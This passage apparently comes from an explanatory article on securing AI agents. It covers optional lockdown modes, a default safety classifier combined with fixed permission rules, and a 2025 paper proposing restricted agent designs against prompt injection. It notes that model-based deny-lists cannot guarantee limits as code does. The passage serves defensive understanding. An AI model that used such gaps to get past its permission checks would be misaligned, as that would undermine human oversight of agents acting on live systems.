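Large companies have so far made their strictest controls optional and relied on filters by default. ChatGPT's users have to turn on Lockdown Mode themselves. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its classifier, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Fixed permission rules still apply before the classifier checks a command, so a cautious customer can combine the two. Anthropic also lets customers list actions that the classifier must never approve, but a model has to recognise those actions, so the list can't guarantee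 a limit the way ordinary code can. For risky changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted by Conffab, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. It instead proposes designs that restrict what each agent can do, and applies them to ten kinds of agent, from simple computer assistants to programming tools. A fixed plan or a short list of permitted actions limits a specialized agent much less than a general-purpose one, because the developer can foresee most of what the specialized agent will need to do.
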